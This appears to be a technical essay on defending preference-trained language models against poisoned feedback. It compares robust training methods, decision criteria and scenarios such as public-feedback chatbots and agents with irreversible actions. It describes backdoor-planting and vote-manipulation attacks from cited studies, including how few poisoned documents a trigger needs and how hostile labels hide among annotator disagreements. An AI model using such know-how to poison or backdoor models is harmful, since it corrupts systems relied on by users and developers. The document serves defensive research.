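In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K reduced divergence from the clean policy by 0.137 under the top-impact attack. The same setting increased divergence by 0.018 on clean data. If we treat this divergence as the loss, the break-even probability of an attack is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.137), or about 12%.

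Adding trimming to the penalty reduced divergence by only 0.012 under the targeted attack. On clean data, it raises divergence by 0.011, from 0.069 to 0.080. Yang and colleagues don't report the 0.080 for clean data, but it can be inferred from their top-impact attack, where the combined method had the same divergence. Trimming deletes every flipped pair in that attack, so the method trains on the same data as it would without an attack.

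| Choice | Attack | Clean cost | Saving | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Trim-K instead of DPO | Top-impact | 0.007 | 0.091 | 7% |
| Trim-K instead of DPO | Top-impact | 0.018 | 0.137 | 12% |
| Penalty instead of DPO | Targeted | 0.069 | 0.159 | 30% |
| Trimming added to the penalty | Targeted | 0.011 | 0.012 | 48% |
| Trim-K instead of DPO | Targeted | 0.018 | −0.046 | Never |

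When the benefit of robustness is small, the threshold is sensitive to the loss in clean performance. If that loss were 0.02, the threshold in the second row would rise only to 13%, but the threshold in the fourth would rise to 63%.

With more than two options, the methods must be compared with each other as well as with ordinary training. Trim-K's loss is 0.011 higher than Soft-Trim-K's on clean data but 0.046 lower under the top-impact attack, so Trim-K is the better of the two only when the probability of attack is above 19%. Between 7% and 19%, Soft-Trim-K has the lowest expected loss of all the options.

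The probability p refers to one kind of attack at one size. If attackers use either the top-impact attack or the targeted one, Trim-K saves anything on average only if at least a quarter of them use the top-impact attack. The saving also depends on the attack's size. In the smaller tests on Stanford Human Preferences, regularised Trim-K's saving ranged from −0.015 when the attacker flipped 5% of labels to 0.071 at 30%. If the four tested sizes are equally likely, the average saving is 0.024, about a third of the saving at the largest size.

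### Attack odds and severity

Harm under attack may also matter more than an equal loss on an ordinary day. If it is s times as costly, sg replaces g. With a severity of ten, the threshold for Trim-K against the top-impact attack falls from 12% to 1.3%. The rule can also be written as

p/(1 − p) × s > c/g

so a defence pays when the odds of an attack, multiplied by its severity, exceed the ratio of cost to saving.

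The rule that Bose and colleagues use to choose settings, b + κc, has the same form, although their c is the certified loss under attack and b the loss on clean data. A setting's expected loss is (1 − p)b + psc. Dividing by 1 − p doesn't change which setting is best, and it gives b + κc with

κ = p/(1 − p) × s

At a 5% attack probability, the odds are 1 to 19, so a severity of ten gives a κ of 0.53. Because the certified loss is an upper bound, this κ errs towards caution and penalises settings whose proofs are loose. Yan and colleagues' mixture of nominal and worst-case reward can be read the same way. At λ = 0.6, training proceeds as if the worst plausible reward had a 40% chance of being the true one.

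A κ of 1 fits an attack that has a 50% chance of happening and a severity of 1. It also fits one that has a 1% chance and a severity of 99. The two are equivalent under expected loss, but a developer may not want to treat them alike.

### Four criteria, one table

Consider three invented systems and three possible situations. The losses are in arbitrary units:

| System | No attack (90%) | Moderate attack (9%) | Extreme attack (1%) | Expected loss | Worst case | Largest regret | Average of worst 10% |
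|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 10 | 60 | 1.5 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Light defence | 2 | 4 | 35 | 2.5 | 35 | 15 | 7.1 |
| Heavy defence | 18 | 18 | 20 | 18.0 | 20 | 18 | 18.2 |

A system's regret in a situation is how much more it loses than the best system for that situation. Under the extreme attack, for example, the light defence loses 35 and the heavy one loses 20, so the light defence has a regret of 15.

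The standard system has the lowest expected loss. Minimising expected loss suits a developer who knows roughly how often attacks happen and can recover from them, because good and bad periods then average out. But if the extreme attack had a probability of 5% instead of 1%, the light defence would have the lowest expected loss, and nobody can reliably tell 1% from 5% for an attack that has never happened.

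Minimax regret selects the system whose largest regret is smallest, here the light defence. It needs no probabilities, so it is useful when the attack rate is unknown. Its weakness is that irrelevant options can change the choice. Suppose a fourth system loses 30 units in the first two situations and nothing under the extreme attack. The light defence's largest regret rises to 35 and the heavy defence's to 20, so the criterion now ranks the heavy defence above the light one, although neither has changed.

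The worst-case criterion selects the heavy defence. It makes most sense for irreversible harm, which later successes can't offset. However, it would select the same system even if the extreme attack had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, and the developer would then lose 18 units almost every day to guard against it. Yan and colleagues add that a worst-case solution is only as good as the list of possibilities it considers, and such a list is hard to draw up for language models.

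Averaging the losses in the worst tail is a compromise between using the average loss and using the worst-case loss. Averaging over the worst 10% of outcomes favours the light defence, while averaging over the worst 1% favours the heavy one. A developer who has rough probabilities and faces irreversible harm can use this criterion without letting a one-in-a-billion attack determine the choice. But the size of the tail is a judgement, and there is little data on rare attacks for estimating the losses in it.

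One way to limit overcaution is to list an attack only if someone can describe who would carry it out, through which channel, and with how many examples.

### What attackers can realistically change

In some systems, any user can contribute training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. The developers did no major filtering of this data and kept adversarial examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one user without special access can change a model's behavior for everyone through prompts and votes. The user prompts the model repeatedly until it happens to produce a harmful response, then votes for that response. After training on such votes, the model repeated invented facts, wrote less secure code or gave false financial news.

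Harmful votes are not always part of a plan. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user gave positive feedback after getting the model to break its safety rules.

Paid annotators are fewer and easier to identify, but they make many errors. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. An attacker could hide hostile labels among the ordinary disagreements between human annotators and experts. The disagreement rate of about 30% doesn't estimate how many labels are hostile, because it includes honest disagreement.

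The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may also not grow in proportion to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In a fine-tuning experiment, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

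Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, though further training on clean text weakened one of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much easier than stealing data, and that the largest model they tested was far smaller than frontier systems. An older study, *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), found that larger models were harder to attack, with the poisoned share needed for a reliable attack rising from 3% for a model with 7 billion parameters to 10% for one with 30 billion. That attack used a trigger made of several parts, which may explain some of the difference. Souly and colleagues also did not train on preferences, so their figure of 250 is a reason to worry about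 small poison counts, but not an estimate of how many an attack on a reward model would need.

Average quality seems to depend on the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with different shares of corruption and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law in the corrupted share. They prove that in a smooth model the damage should normally grow with the square of the share, so cutting the share tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. In the paper's simplified model, where rare examples carry much of the information, the exponent can be two thirds or lower. At two thirds, cutting the share tenfold still leaves more than a fifth of the damage.

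A few hundred poisoned examples in a large dataset can plant one specific behaviour while leaving average performance almost unchanged, so a good score on a clean benchmark doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Counts, percentages and guarantees

Suppose a dataset grows tenfold. An attacker limited by effort may still make only 250 changes, while one who controls a fixed share of accounts makes ten times as many as before. The guarantees respond differently:

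| Guarantee | Attacker makes the same number of changes | Attacker changes the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for random flips | The flip rate falls tenfold, so there is less to correct | The correction stays the same and sampling error falls |
| Trim-K's bound on the gradient error | Falls about tenfold | Stays the same, but K has to rise tenfold |
| Vote of 20 models | Still covers at most nine changes | Covers a tenth of the share it covered before |
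| Vote with shards of a fixed size | Covers about ten times as many changes | Covers about the same share |
| Long-run certificate for live feedback | The effect of the changes fades as honest items arrive | The bound stays the same |

To certify a vote against 250 changes to the training data, at least 501 models must all agree. If the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF were split among 501 models, each would train on about 321. With ten times as much data, each would train on about 3,210. Extra clean data therefore makes it easier to certify robustness to a fixed number of changes, even if it does not dilute a backdoor in a single model.

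The second row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because Trim-K's bound on the policy's weights divides the gradient error by the curvature in the flattest direction. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in m of N comparisons and an attacker flips K of their labels. The average gradient shifts in proportion to K/N, while the curvature along the trigger's direction is proportional to m/N. Their ratio is proportional to K/m, so adding comparisons that don't contain the trigger does not help. This argument applies to log-linear policies, but it suggests one reason why, in neural networks too, the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share.

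### Summarisation with paid annotators

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summarisation as an early use of learned preferences. When a company pays annotators to compare summaries, the main threat is ordinary error. The company can test annotators against experts and retrain if the summaries get worse, so expected loss is a reasonable criterion.

The suitable guarantee is rDPO's correction for random flips. Its price is having to estimate the flip rate, and it leaves deliberate flips uncovered.

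An outsider might also bribe an annotator or get hired as one. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating contractors as a possible route but say its feasibility is less well studied than that of poisoning the public web. If the company puts the chance of this at 2%, neither version of Trim-K breaks even at a severity of 1. Limiting how many labels any one person supplies has a smaller downside.

A company that wants a certificate could put all of each annotator's comparisons in the same shard. One hostile annotator can then change only one model's vote, however many labels they supply. With 20 models that all agree, the result is safe against nine hostile annotators instead of nine altered comparisons. Training on small shards lowers accuracy, and the loss may be larger here because each model learns from only a few people's tastes. A mistake in the instructions given to every annotator would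 still affect all 20 models, and the certificate doesn't stop a policy from exploiting errors the models share.

### A chatbot that learns from public feedback

Somebody will almost certainly submit hostile feedback to a public chatbot. At an attack probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, so a defence is worthwhile even if it reduces performance without an attack by almost nine times as much as it improves performance under one. The share of feedback that attackers control is harder to estimate. Minimax regret over a range of shares, such as 0.1% to 5%, is more suitable than an expected loss based on an invented probability for each share.

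If the damage from one attack lasts for ten retraining updates before anyone notices, the saving counts ten times, which affects the threshold in the same way as a severity of ten.

Bose and colleagues' certificate fits this threat best because it covers attackers who adapt to each update, although so far only for linear reward models. However, settings that limit attackers also limit honest users, so the chatbot adjusts more slowly when their preferences change.

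A limit on average loss does not protect against the attack that Hillel and colleagues demonstrated, because a false claim about one company affects few conversations and hardly moves the average. To keep attackers within the assumed share, the developer also has to make accounts hard to create or limit each account's influence.

The Meta AI system has a different kind of safeguard. Besides the reward model trained on users' reactions, its developers trained the policy with two others, one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' preferences, and one for safety. Public feedback therefore cannot directly change the safety scores, although the policy still responds to all three models together. The separation is useful even without attackers, because users rarely love a refusal, and the model trained on their reactions sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

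### An agent that can take irreversible actions

An agent that can transfer money, delete records or publish code needs protection against a few specific outcomes. An attacker might plant a backdoor that triggers one harmful action, or a policy might learn such an action because the reward model overrates it.

The most suitable guarantee against tampered training data is a certificate that no attack within the budget can produce any action on a list of harmful ones. Ghitu and Wicker provide this kind of guarantee by having 500 models vote on tool calls. Voting slows responses and probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

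Suppose such a vote causes ten extra ordinary mistakes per hundred tasks and, during an attack, prevents 50 harmful actions per hundred tasks. If each harmful action is as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the break-even probability of an attack is 10/50,010, or about one in 5,000. Nobody can measure an attack probability that precisely, so a worst-case or tail criterion, applied to a short list of actions, is more practical. But severe enough harm would justify almost any defence, whatever its drawbacks, so the developer should also compare the vote with simpler controls, such as denying the agent permission to make large payments.

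The vote doesn't cover backdoors planted during pretraining, the stage where Souly and colleagues planted their 250 documents. All 500 models share the same pretraining, so such a backdoor could appear in every one. The certificate also doesn't cover harmful actions missing from the list, individually harmless steps that together cause harm, hostile text that the agent reads while working, or a policy that finds the reward model's own errors.

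### Screening the data

Screening for suspicious examples is often the defence that takes the least effort, and it works best when the poisoned examples look unusual. If a reviewer checks a random 1% of a dataset that contains 250 poisoned examples, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one, but the reviewer still has to recognise it.

Flipped labels are harder to recognise. Suppose experts check 1,000 labels from an annotator they normally agree with 70% of the time. They should disagree with about 300, give or take 14 by chance. If the annotator deliberately reverses 20 correct labels, the total rises to about 320, which is too small an increase to prove tampering. Filters can also miss attacks that never include the target response in the data, such as one cited by Souly and colleagues. Strict filtering can also reduce performance on clean data. The Meta AI developers avoided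 it partly because they worried about introducing new biases.

Even imperfect screening can change whether robust training is worthwhile. If it stops 80% of attacks, a 20% chance of a top-impact attack falls to 4%, below the 7% at which Soft-Trim-K breaks even. However, the attacks that get through may be the more sophisticated ones, so the saving g may change.

### Abstaining and human review

A reward model can also abstain and pass the case to a person when its margin is small or its certificate is below the expected budget. If a review costs 1 unit and a wrong action costs 100, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong action exceeds 1%. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 1.25%. When an agent takes thousands of actions a day but only a few are irreversible, reviewing all of those few may cost less than a robust model.

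Abstaining doesn't catch confident errors, because a reward model can be stable and wrong. Attackers can also force many abstentions and overwhelm the reviewers. Human review of preference judgements is also fallible, as the 70% agreement with experts shows. But checking whether a payment goes to the right account should be easier than judging which of two summaries is better.

### A standard model with a robust fallback

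A mixed design is meant to keep the accuracy of a standard model and the protection of a robust one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combined the output probabilities of two image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the mixture's clean accuracy was 85.21%, ten points above any model then on a public robustness leaderboard. Its accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 38.72%, the second highest on that leaderboard.

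A mixture with a fixed ratio can be certified. Suppose the robust model has a weight of 0.8 and gives response A at least a 0.7 probability of being preferred under any allowed attack. At worst, the attacker makes the standard model certain that B is better. The mixture then gives A a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so A still wins. If the robust model gives A only 0.6, the mixture gives it 0.48 and B wins. In general, the robust model's lead, meaning its probability for A minus its probability for B, has to exceed (1 − α)/α, where α is its weight. The weight must therefore be above one half, which limits how much the standard model can improve clean performance.

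The calculation holds for any probability the standard model gives, so it also covers a standard model trained on poisoned data, as long as the robust model's lead is certified against the same poisoning. Mixing raw reward scores removes this protection, because a poisoned model could give a score large enough to outweigh any lead.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues obtained their best results by varying the ratio between the standard and robust models. A detector estimates whether an input is an attack and gives the robust model more weight if it seems to be. The detector recognised the kinds of attack in its training data but may miss others, and the certificate for a fixed ratio doesn't apply when the ratio varies. The detector also examines only inputs, so if someone has poisoned the standard model's training data to make it favour a particular brand, an ordinary question about that brand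 contains nothing unusual to detect.
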